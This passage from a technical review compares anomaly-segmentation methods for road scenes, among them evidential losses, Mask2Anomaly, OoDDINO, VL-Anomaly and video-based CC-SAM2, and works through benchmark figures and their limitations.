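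Even a simple distance can work well on small obstacles. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from a class average, in units of that class's spread. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026) includes a detector of this type among its baselines. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, its FPR95 was 8.7%, compared with 36.1% for softmax entropy. That test scores the whole scene, including ordinary class boundaries, so a score based on feature distance doesn't have to produce many false alarms there.

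The same detector failed on RoadAnomaly21, where its FPR95 was 87.0%, compared with 73.0% for entropy. The surroundings in that dataset are more varied and may all look far from the Cityscapes averages. Because the detector succeeded on Lost and Found, street appearance can't be the only reason the flows failed on Lost and Found. The choice of network, layer and distance must also matter.

### Density paired with entropy

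In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) measure epistemic uncertainty with feature density and aleatoric uncertainty with softmax entropy. Their method, DDU, fits one Gaussian per class to the features of a trained network and computes density from these Gaussians. They found that features of the same class were similar even at distant positions in the image, so a single set of Gaussians serves every pixel.

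"Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation" compares DDU with softmax entropy, dropout with five passes and an ensemble of three networks on photographs from Pascal VOC. At most thresholds, DDU's density score best predicted which pixels the network had labelled correctly. DDU took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 1,577 for dropout and 876 for the ensemble.

In the example images, entropy and density flagged different regions, as hoped. Entropy was high along the edges of objects. In one photograph, the network mislabelled a large patch, and density was low across the whole patch while entropy was high only at its edge. But these are only a few examples, and the numerical tests contain no unknown objects.

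Density identified errors better than entropy did, which is slightly puzzling because density would miss errors at edges if it stayed high there. Perhaps most errors in these photographs were large patches, or perhaps density fell at edges too.

Postels and colleagues got the opposite result on street scenes. They tested several methods on Cityscapes images with blur, noise and other corruptions, and on simulated streets that became darker and rainier. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for separating correctly labelled pixels from mislabelled ones, where 0.5 is chance.

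| Score | Corrupted Cityscapes | Simulated streets |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| DDU density | 0.731 | 0.467 |

On the simulated streets, density was slightly worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain much information unrelated to whether the label is correct. For example, a wet road at dusk may have rare features and still be labeled correctly.

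This doesn't rule out density as an anomaly score, and Postels and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can detect anomalies well. But a density-based detector will flag a correctly labelled wet road if density is low there. In a car, entropy is probably the better warning that the model has mislabelled a known class, even if density is better at finding unknown objects.

### Evidence instead of probability

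An evidential network keeps the overall level of support that softmax discards. It outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and these amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With $C$ classes and logits $f_i$,

$$e_i = \max(f_i,0) \qquad \alpha_i = e_i + 1 \qquad S = \sum_i \alpha_i \qquad p_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{S}$$

The anomaly score is the vacuity, $C/S$, where $S$ is the Dirichlet strength. It is 1 when there is no evidence for any class and falls toward 0 as evidence accumulates, whichever classes the evidence supports.

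The table shows three pixels with 19 classes.

| Evidence | Strength $S$ | Largest probability | Entropy (nats) | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 for road | 219 | 92% | 0.52 | 0.087 |
| 100 for road, 100 for pavement | 219 | 46% | 1.13 | 0.087 |
| 2 for road | 21 | 14% | 2.89 | 0.90 |

The second pixel could be a kerb. The network is undecided, so the entropy is more than twice that of the first pixel, but the vacuity is the same. At the third pixel, the network has little evidence for any class, as it should for an unknown object.

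In the earlier interpolation example, the logits for road and pavement changed from (10, 0) to (0, 10). If the other logits are negative, total evidence is 10 at every point, so vacuity stays at 0.66. An unknown object with logits of 6 and 0 would stand out, with a vacuity of 0.76. Logits at real kerbs may not follow this pattern.

Suppose the logits change from (10, −10) to (−10, 10) across the kerb. Both are 0 at the midpoint, so there is no evidence, vacuity is 1, and the kerb looks more anomalous than the object. Evidential training does not discourage negative logits like these, because the network treats every negative logit as zero evidence. Brosch and colleagues report logits from about −550 to 1,500 in their DeepLabV3+ network.

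SegFormer, a transformer, had a related problem. About 12% of pixels had only negative logits and therefore no evidence, even though the network had produced a valid label for them. Brosch and colleagues replaced $\max(f,0)$ with the smooth function $\ln(1+e^f)$, which is always positive.

### Does training produce low evidence?

A common training loss for evidential networks adds the variance of the Dirichlet distribution to the squared error, where $y_i$ is 1 for the annotated class and 0 for the others:

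$$\ell = \sum_i \left[(p_i-y_i)^2 + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{S+1}\right]$$

Suppose half the labels at a kerb are "road" and half are "pavement", and the network divides its evidence equally between them. The average loss falls from 0.91 with a total evidence of 2 to 0.51 with 200 and 0.50 with 2,000. More evidence always lowers the loss, even though the pixel is ambiguous.

The best output is also the same whether the pattern appears in five training images or in all of them, so evidence is not a count of similar examples, despite its name. This isn't a problem for a kerb, where evidence is high and vacuity is therefore low. But, as with cross-entropy, the loss doesn't determine the output on a sheep.

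One answer to this objection is to add a penalty to the loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the predicted Dirichlet distribution to a flat one. This penalizes evidence, so the network should produce it only where it improves predictions. But the penalty acts only on training pixels, and an unknown object may activate the same features as a person, so the network may still produce evidence for the person class.

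In Brosch and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not reliably help. With one version of their loss, adding the penalty raised FPR95 on LostAndFound-NoKnown from 17.6% to between 25.5% and 38.2%, depending on the penalty's weight.

The other answer is to train the network on examples where it should find no evidence for any class. Dirichlet prior networks, which Malinin and Gales proposed in 2018, do this to capture distributional uncertainty, which arises when an input doesn't match the training distribution. A familiar but ambiguous pixel should produce a narrow Dirichlet distribution centred on an even split between classes, while an unknown object should produce a flat one.

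Blum and colleagues trained such a network with Cityscapes void regions as the unknown examples. It had by far the highest average precision in their Lost and Found comparison, at 34.3% against 9.8% for mutual information. In their example images, it also distinguished anomalies from streets that merely looked different. But it scored some anomalous pixels so low that a threshold catching 95% of all anomalous pixels also flagged 47.4% of normal pixels on Lost and Found and 84.6% on Static. Training was often unstable, and mean intersection over union on Cityscapes fell from 80.3% to 70.5%.

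### Wasserstein evidential segmentation

Brosch and colleagues change the loss instead of adding unknown examples. They base it on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. They treat all classes as equally far apart, which reduces the first-order loss to $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the annotated class $y$. Higher orders are meant to give large mismatches more weight.

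At an ambiguous pixel, the first-order Wasserstein loss pushes predictions toward certainty, although Brosch and colleagues argue that it lets uncertainty remain and that squared error is what pushes toward certainty. If 60% of labels at a kerb are "road" and 40% are "pavement", predicting those proportions gives an average Wasserstein loss of 0.48, while predicting "road" with certainty gives 0.40. Squared error is lowest when the predicted probability of "road" is 60%. Brosch and colleagues also include squared error with a weight of about 0.45, which would move the best prediction for "road" from 100% to about 71%, ignoring the other terms and assuming plenty of evidence.

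They trained DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer on Cityscapes with three Wasserstein orders and many different weights. A third term, the Dice loss, rewards overlap between whole predicted and annotated regions. To compare with other methods, they used DeepLabV3+ with the second-order loss, squared error and Dice, but no Kullback–Leibler penalty. Each table cell shows the area under the precision-recall curve, then FPR95.

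| Test set | Softmax entropy | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | Wasserstein evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 47.1% / 21.6% | 36.8% / 35.6% | 2.9% / 82.0% | 62.9% / 49.0% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 28.4% / 26.7% | 4.9% / 50.3% | 1.1% / 77.2% | 7.1% / 53.9% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 15.8% / 36.1% | 14.4% / 47.8% | 0.3% / 90.4% | 18.0% / 44.3% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 30.0% / 73.0% | 28.9% / 69.5% | 17.7% / 91.1% | 57.9% / 51.7% |

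The evidential network had a larger precision-recall area than both sampling methods on every set, and it needs only one pass. Its FPR95 was worse than dropout's on the two road-only sets and worse than entropy's on every set except RoadAnomaly21. Brosch and colleagues claim particularly clear gains on RoadObstacle21, but their table shows a precision-recall area of 7.1% there, against 28.4% for entropy.

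The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the ensemble figures are identical to those Chan and colleagues published in 2021, which came from different networks. Small changes to the loss also had large effects. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, lowering the Dice weight from 0.75 to 0.70 reduced the precision-recall area from 62.9% to 47.5%, and raising it to 0.80 reduced the area to 27.4%. Brosch and colleagues chose the second-order loss after seeing results on the same benchmarks, which probably makes the comparison too favourable to it.

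The second-order versions were worse at ordinary segmentation. DeepLabV3+ dropped sharply on Cityscapes, from a mean intersection over union of 80.1% with normal training to at most 62.7%. SegFormer dropped much less, from 84.0% to about 80.5%. SegFormer's best second-order version reached a precision-recall area of 64.5% on RoadAnomaly21, but its FPR95 was still 72.4%.

Brosch and colleagues show heat maps of vacuity but don't measure it at class boundaries. Their benchmark results suggest that boundaries outside the road are not the main problem, since FPR95 was 49.0% on the road-only LostAndFound-NoKnown and 44.3% on the fully labelled Fishyscapes Lost and Found, though the images differ. In the road-only test, the network must have assigned so much evidence for known classes to some obstacle pixels that a threshold low enough to catch them also flagged about half the ordinary road.

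## Do object-level decisions help, and what happens to small distant obstacles?

Classifying whole regions instead of single pixels can remove many false positives, but one wrong decision can then erase an entire obstacle. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) cut FPR95 from 24.1% to 9.5% by setting the anomaly scores of background regions to zero. In a test from *OoDDINO*, clearing everything outside an object detector's boxes raised FPR95 from 0.09% to 15.3%. Small, distant obstacles are the most at risk, because a network may not recognize them as separate regions.

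The figures below use "AP" for the area under the precision-recall curve as well.

### How a mask-based network scores a kerb

Rai and colleagues' method, Mask2Anomaly, builds on Mask2Former, a network that proposes 100 masks for each image. Each mask gives every pixel a membership between 0 and 1 and has one set of class probabilities for the whole region. During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated region with one proposed mask, and the network learns to label the leftover masks "no object" (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023, in *Mask2Anomaly*, an extended version of the paper). The annotations don't mark the thin strip where road meets pavement as a separate region, so training does little to make the network propose a mask for it.

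If $c_{ik}$ is the probability that mask $i$ belongs to class $k$, and $m_i$ is a pixel's membership of that mask, the pixel's anomaly score is

$$f = 1 - \max_k \sum_i c_{ik}\,m_i$$

The table shows some invented memberships for one road mask and one pavement mask, assuming the network is certain of both classes.

| Pixel | Road membership | Pavement membership | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
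| Road | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Kerb, both masks fade out | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kerb, masks overlap | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Unknown object outside both masks | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Unknown object inside the road mask | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Unlike softmax probabilities, memberships don't have to add up to one. An object that no mask covers can therefore get a much higher score than the kerb. But the kerb can still get a fairly high score, and an object inside the road mask looks normal.

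Look-alike classes also remain a problem. If a single mask covers an overgrown bank and splits its class probability evenly between vegetation and terrain, the whole bank scores about 0.5.

Switching to masks was not enough by itself. Scored by maximum softmax probability, Mask2Former had an AP of 10.6% and an FPR95 of 89% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images. Jung and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel network, scored the same way, had a lower AP of 6.0% but a much better FPR95 of 45.6%.

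Rai and colleagues argue that Mask2Former can miss anomalies in the background because its attention mechanism refines each mask using only the image features inside the mask's current outline. When they extended attention to features outside the outline, AP rose to 32.4% and FPR95 fell to 26.0%. Also training on pasted COCO objects raised AP to 69.0% and lowered FPR95 to 24.1%.

### Mask2Anomaly's refinement mask

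Rai and colleagues then added a step that removes scores from most of the background. They divide classes into "things", which are countable objects such as cars and people, and "stuff", which covers shapeless regions such as sky, vegetation and road. They assume that unknown objects resemble things and often lie on the road. The refinement mask $R$ is 1 in regions that the network confidently labels as a thing or as road, and 0 in other stuff. Multiplying by it gives the final score:

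$$f_{\text{refined}} = R \times f$$

This reduced FPR95 from 24.1% to 9.5% on the Lost and Found validation images, but AP rose only from 69.0% to 69.4%. Clearing the things instead raised FPR95 to 39.1%.

AP barely changed, so most of the false positives that the step removed probably had fairly low scores. They may have been in large areas such as trees and buildings more often than along the brightest boundaries, although Rai and colleagues' example images show the step removing false positives from both.

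Which boundaries the method can remove depends on the classes that meet there. Between trees and sky, it removes the scores on both sides. At a kerb, it removes them only on the pavement side, and around a parked car it leaves the scores on the car itself. Some false positives near the driving vehicle's path can therefore remain.

The full method didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary classes. Its mean intersection over union on Cityscapes was 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for Mask2Former.

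### An unknown object on the grass

The refinement mask can erase an unknown object that isn't on the road. If the network includes a cow on a verge in a "terrain" mask, the cow's anomaly score becomes zero, however high it was before. Rai and colleagues tested the step only on Lost and Found, where the obstacles are on the road, so the test couldn't reveal this problem.

It is also unclear what happens to an object that no mask covers. The paper describes the step as clearing only the unwanted stuff masks, so the object would keep its score. But the formula for $R$ also clears any pixel outside a thing or road mask with a class probability above 95%, so the object would lose its score because the network couldn't classify it.

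On Lost and Found, the full method can have given a score of zero to at most about 5% of the obstacle pixels. If more of them had a score of zero, reaching 95% recall would require flagging every pixel in the image, and FPR95 would be far higher than 9.5%.

The step appears less safe without training on pasted objects. In a version with the wider attention but no such training, adding the refinement mask raised FPR95 from 26.0% to 87.1%, possibly because the mask cleared many obstacle pixels.

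Mask2Anomaly had an FPR95 of 0.2% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's RoadObstacle21 test set and 14.6% on its RoadAnomaly21 test set, where objects can be anywhere in the image. The higher rate on RoadAnomaly21 would make sense if the method missed objects away from the road, but the two sets also differ in scenes and object types.

### Boxes from an object detector

*OoDDINO* uses an object detector, Grounding DINO, to draw boxes around possible anomalies, and a separate network to score the pixels. The simplest way to combine the two is to treat every pixel outside the boxes as normal, but this fails if the detector misses an object.

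*OoDDINO* instead predicts two thresholds for each image, one for pixels inside the boxes and one for pixels outside. A pixel outside every box can still count as anomalous if its score is high enough. *OoDDINO* also gives the detector the predicted classes, the softmax entropy and another map of softmax confidence as extra inputs.

The table shows how each part affects the results when the pixel scores come from residual pattern learning, the method with the frozen segmentation network. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95.

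| Version | Road Anomaly | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel scores only | 71.6% / 17.7% | 88.6% / 7.2% | 96.9% / 0.09% |
| Clear everything outside boxes | 63.3% / 28.5% | 75.5% / 21.3% | 77.1% / 15.3% |
| Boxes with two thresholds | 76.6% / 12.6% | 89.1% / 6.5% | 97.1% / 0.08% |
| Boxes with extra inputs | 85.1% / 9.6% | 88.9% / 6.7% | 97.1% / 0.07% |
| Full method | 87.1% / 4.8% | 92.1% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 0.05% |

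Clearing everything outside the boxes made both measures worse on all three sets. The paper attributes this to missed objects and false detections. Either of the two additions more than offset this loss on Road Anomaly and the obstacle track. So uncertainty can help an object detector even when it is a poor anomaly score on its own.

The full method doesn't improve every metric for every detector. With pixel scores from RbA, FPR95 on the anomaly track's test images fell from 11.6% to 7.7%, but AP also fell, from 90.9% to 85.6%. The average sIoU, which measures overlap with real objects, fell from 55.7% to 46.2% on the anomaly track but rose from 58.4% to 73.0% on the obstacle track. The average component $F_1$ on the obstacle track also rose, from 60.9% to 89.9%.

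### Comparing regions with class names

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* introduces VL-Anomaly, which extends Mask2Anomaly by training image features to match the names of the 19 known classes. The names are represented by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. A tree with an unusual texture should then still match "vegetation" and get a low anomaly score.

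The score combines three measures of how well a pixel fits class $k$:

$$f = 1 - \max_k \left(0.7\,S_{\text{mask}}^{(k)} + 0.2\,S_{\text{text}}^{(k)} + 0.1\,S_{\text{image}}^{(k)}\right)$$

The first is the mask network's confidence, and the second is the similarity between the local features and the class name. The third compares the whole image with the class name, so it has the same value at every pixel.

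| Test set | Mask2Anomaly, AP / FPR95 | VL-Anomaly, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 88.7% / 14.6% | 95.1% / 3.5% |
| Road Anomaly | 79.7% / 13.2% | 79.2% / 12.9% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 93.3% / 0.2% | 91.0% / 0.6% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 46.0% / 4.4% | 69.5% / 8.4% |

The large improvement on RoadAnomaly21 fits the claim that language reduces false positives in varied scenery. But both measures were slightly worse on RoadObstacle21, where only the road area is evaluated.

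VL-Anomaly's gain in AP over Mask2Anomaly on Lost and Found may not be real. The VL-Anomaly paper describes these as validation results, but its figures for Mask2Anomaly match Rai and colleagues' main benchmark table, not their validation figures of 69.4% AP and 9.5% FPR95. Compared with those validation figures, VL-Anomaly's AP is almost the same and its FPR95 is about one point lower.

VL-Anomaly's own tests on Lost and Found also suggest that matching whole regions to class names adds little to matching pixels. Matching only the mask features gave an AP of 55.4% and an FPR95 of 16.7%. Matching only the pixel features gave 69.4% and 9.1%, and matching both gave 69.5% and 8.4%. The paper also reports that the weights in the score were adjusted by hand, using several datasets.

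### Looking for gaps in the road

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* looks for obstacles as holes in the road mask. It needs no further training of the segmentation network:

1. Take the mask that usually covers the road, trace its outline and fill it in.
2. Mark the areas inside the outline that the original mask left out.
3. Cut out each gap and use CLIP to compare it with the 19 known classes.
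4. If no known class gets a probability above 80%, give the gap an anomaly score of 0.99.

A parked car also leaves a gap in the road, but CLIP should recognize it in step 3. The baseline is Maskomaly, which computes an anomaly score from Mask2Former's masks.

| Validation set | Maskomaly, AP / FPR95 | With road gaps, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 17.2% / 35.7% | 67.4% / 11.2% |
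| RoadObstacle21 | 88.5% / 2.8% | 93.2% / 0.4% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 94.1% / 2.8% | 92.8% / 2.9% |
| Road Anomaly | 73.2% / 28.9% | 75.3% / 28.9% |

The method reduces FPR95 on Lost and Found by raising the scores of obstacle pixels that Maskomaly had missed, so the threshold for 95% recall can be higher. The last step only raises scores, so the reduction can't come from lowering the scores of kerbs or trees. Adding general prompts such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised AP on Lost and Found to 75.0% but left FPR95 unchanged.

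The method helped little on Road Anomaly, where many objects are large or beside the road. Such an object may not form a hole. If a box overlaps the edge of the road, for example, the traced outline may go around it. A small obstacle also forms no hole if the network includes it in the road mask. The paper doesn't test the road outline without CLIP, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### How size affects detection

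*OoDDINO* reports mean average precision for its detector's boxes on objects of different sizes. This metric measures how well the boxes match real objects, so it isn't comparable with the pixel AP above.

| Test set | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Anomaly | 0.495 | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| Obstacle track | 0.465 | 0.850 | 0.870 |
| Anomaly track | 0.455 | 0.850 | 0.865 |

On every set, the score for small objects is little more than half the score for large ones. These results are about size in the image, not distance, and a nearby bottle may look as small as a distant tyre.

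Mask-based networks also have difficulty with small obstacles. The part of Mask2Anomaly that proposes masks uses feature maps at 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's resolution. In the coarsest map, an obstacle 16 pixels wide spans only half a cell, so the network may include it in the road mask, much as smoothing can blend a small obstacle's score into the road's.

A mistake also affects more pixels when a method decides by region. Wrongly flagging a tree that fills a tenth of the image adds about 10 percentage points to that image's false positive rate. But missing a distant box barely changes the pixel measures, even though the box may be the only obstacle ahead.

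### Using expected size

A nearby leaf and a distant box can have the same width in pixels. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2022), in *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*, help the network distinguish them by telling it how large a one-metre object would appear at each position on the road. For a flat road, this width in pixels is

$$P = \frac{\cos\theta}{H}\,(f\tan\theta - v)$$

Here $H$ is the camera's height in metres, $\theta$ its pitch angle and $f$ its focal length in pixels. The vertical position $v$ is zero at the centre of the image and negative below it. If the camera is level, $P$ is the number of pixel rows below the centre divided by the camera's height.

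Suppose the camera is 1.2 metres above the road and has a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

| | Leaf | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Actual width | 3 cm | 30 cm |
| Distance | 8 m | 80 m |
| Rows below the centre | 300 | 30 |
| Pixels per metre | 250 | 25 |
| Width in the image | 7.5 pixels | 7.5 pixels |

The network receives the map of $P$ at several stages as it builds its output. Lis and colleagues also cut cars, people and signs out of Cityscapes and paste them onto the road as training obstacles, using the map to choose cut-outs whose size in pixels suits each position. A small cut-out of a car may therefore represent an object much smaller than a car.

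In the example image, the network with size-matched training flagged a distant obstacle and ignored leaves near the car. A similar network without this training flagged both. The training addresses false positives on the road surface, such as leaves and wet patches, which a mask for buildings and trees can't remove.

On RoadObstacle21, their method had an average component $F_1$ of 67.1%, compared with 50.7% for DenseHybrid, the next best method compared. But its AP was 75.2%, below DenseHybrid's 87.1%. This could happen if using expected size mainly helped with small obstacles, which have little effect on AP. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, their method was best on both measures, with an $F_1$ of 68.6% and an AP of 87.4%. These comparisons don't separate near obstacles from distant ones.

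The map is least reliable far from the car. If braking tilts the example camera down by one degree, the horizon moves up by about 35 pixels. The true number of pixels per metre is then about 12% higher than the map predicts at the leaf, and more than twice what it predicts at the box's position in the image. A hill can cause similar errors. Lis and colleagues suggest updating the pitch angle while driving.

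### Does video help?

An obstacle grows in the image as the car approaches, so several frames could provide evidence that a single frame doesn't. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on four sets of driving videos. Its best method, CC-SAM2, extends SAM 2, a general model for segmenting images and video, with a part that predicts the known classes. CC-SAM2 takes two frames at a time.

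The table compares CC-SAM2 with the best single-image method for each measure. The Apolloscape set has much longer videos than the others.

| Video set | FPR95, best single-image | FPR95, CC-SAM2 | Component $F_1$, best single-image | Component $F_1$, CC-SAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 22.8% | 6.2% | 46.7% | 14.7% |
| SOS | 7.7% | 3.7% | 32.0% | 28.1% |
| LidarSOD | 26.1% | 25.6% | 14.9% | 3.3% |
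| Apolloscape | 64.6% | 3.9% | 0.47% | 0.48% |

CC-SAM2 had the lowest FPR95 on every set, but it was worse at detecting separate obstacles on the first three. On Apolloscape, no method had an $F_1$ above 0.5%, so CC-SAM2's low FPR95 there doesn't mean it produced clean detections.

Rai and colleagues attribute the lower FPR95 to information from earlier and later frames, but SAM 2 itself may explain much of it. SAM 2 was trained on millions of masks, while the single-image methods used a different image encoder. Another of their video methods, which combines SAM 2's encoder with a different decoder, had an FPR95 of 53.6% on Lost and Found. Running CC-SAM2 on a single frame would show how much video contributes, but their test of the number of frames starts at two.

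Using more frames didn't consistently help. On SOS, going from two frames to four lowered FPR95 from 3.5% to 2.7%, but AP fell from 65.3% to 42.6%. With eight frames, FPR95 rose to 6.1% and AP fell to 16.9%. Rai and colleagues point out that the dataset has only about three annotated frames per second, so consecutive frames can look quite different. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 31 metres in the roughly 2.2 seconds that eight frames span. They expect longer sequences to work better at a higher frame rate.

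Rai and colleagues also left out many of the obstacles for which video might matter most. Very small obstacles were common in the videos, but the researchers removed those under 225 pixels from Lost and Found and SOS, and those under 100 pixels from LidarSOD. A square of 225 pixels is 15 pixels wide. With the camera in the earlier example, a 30-centimetre box would look smaller than that beyond 40 metres.
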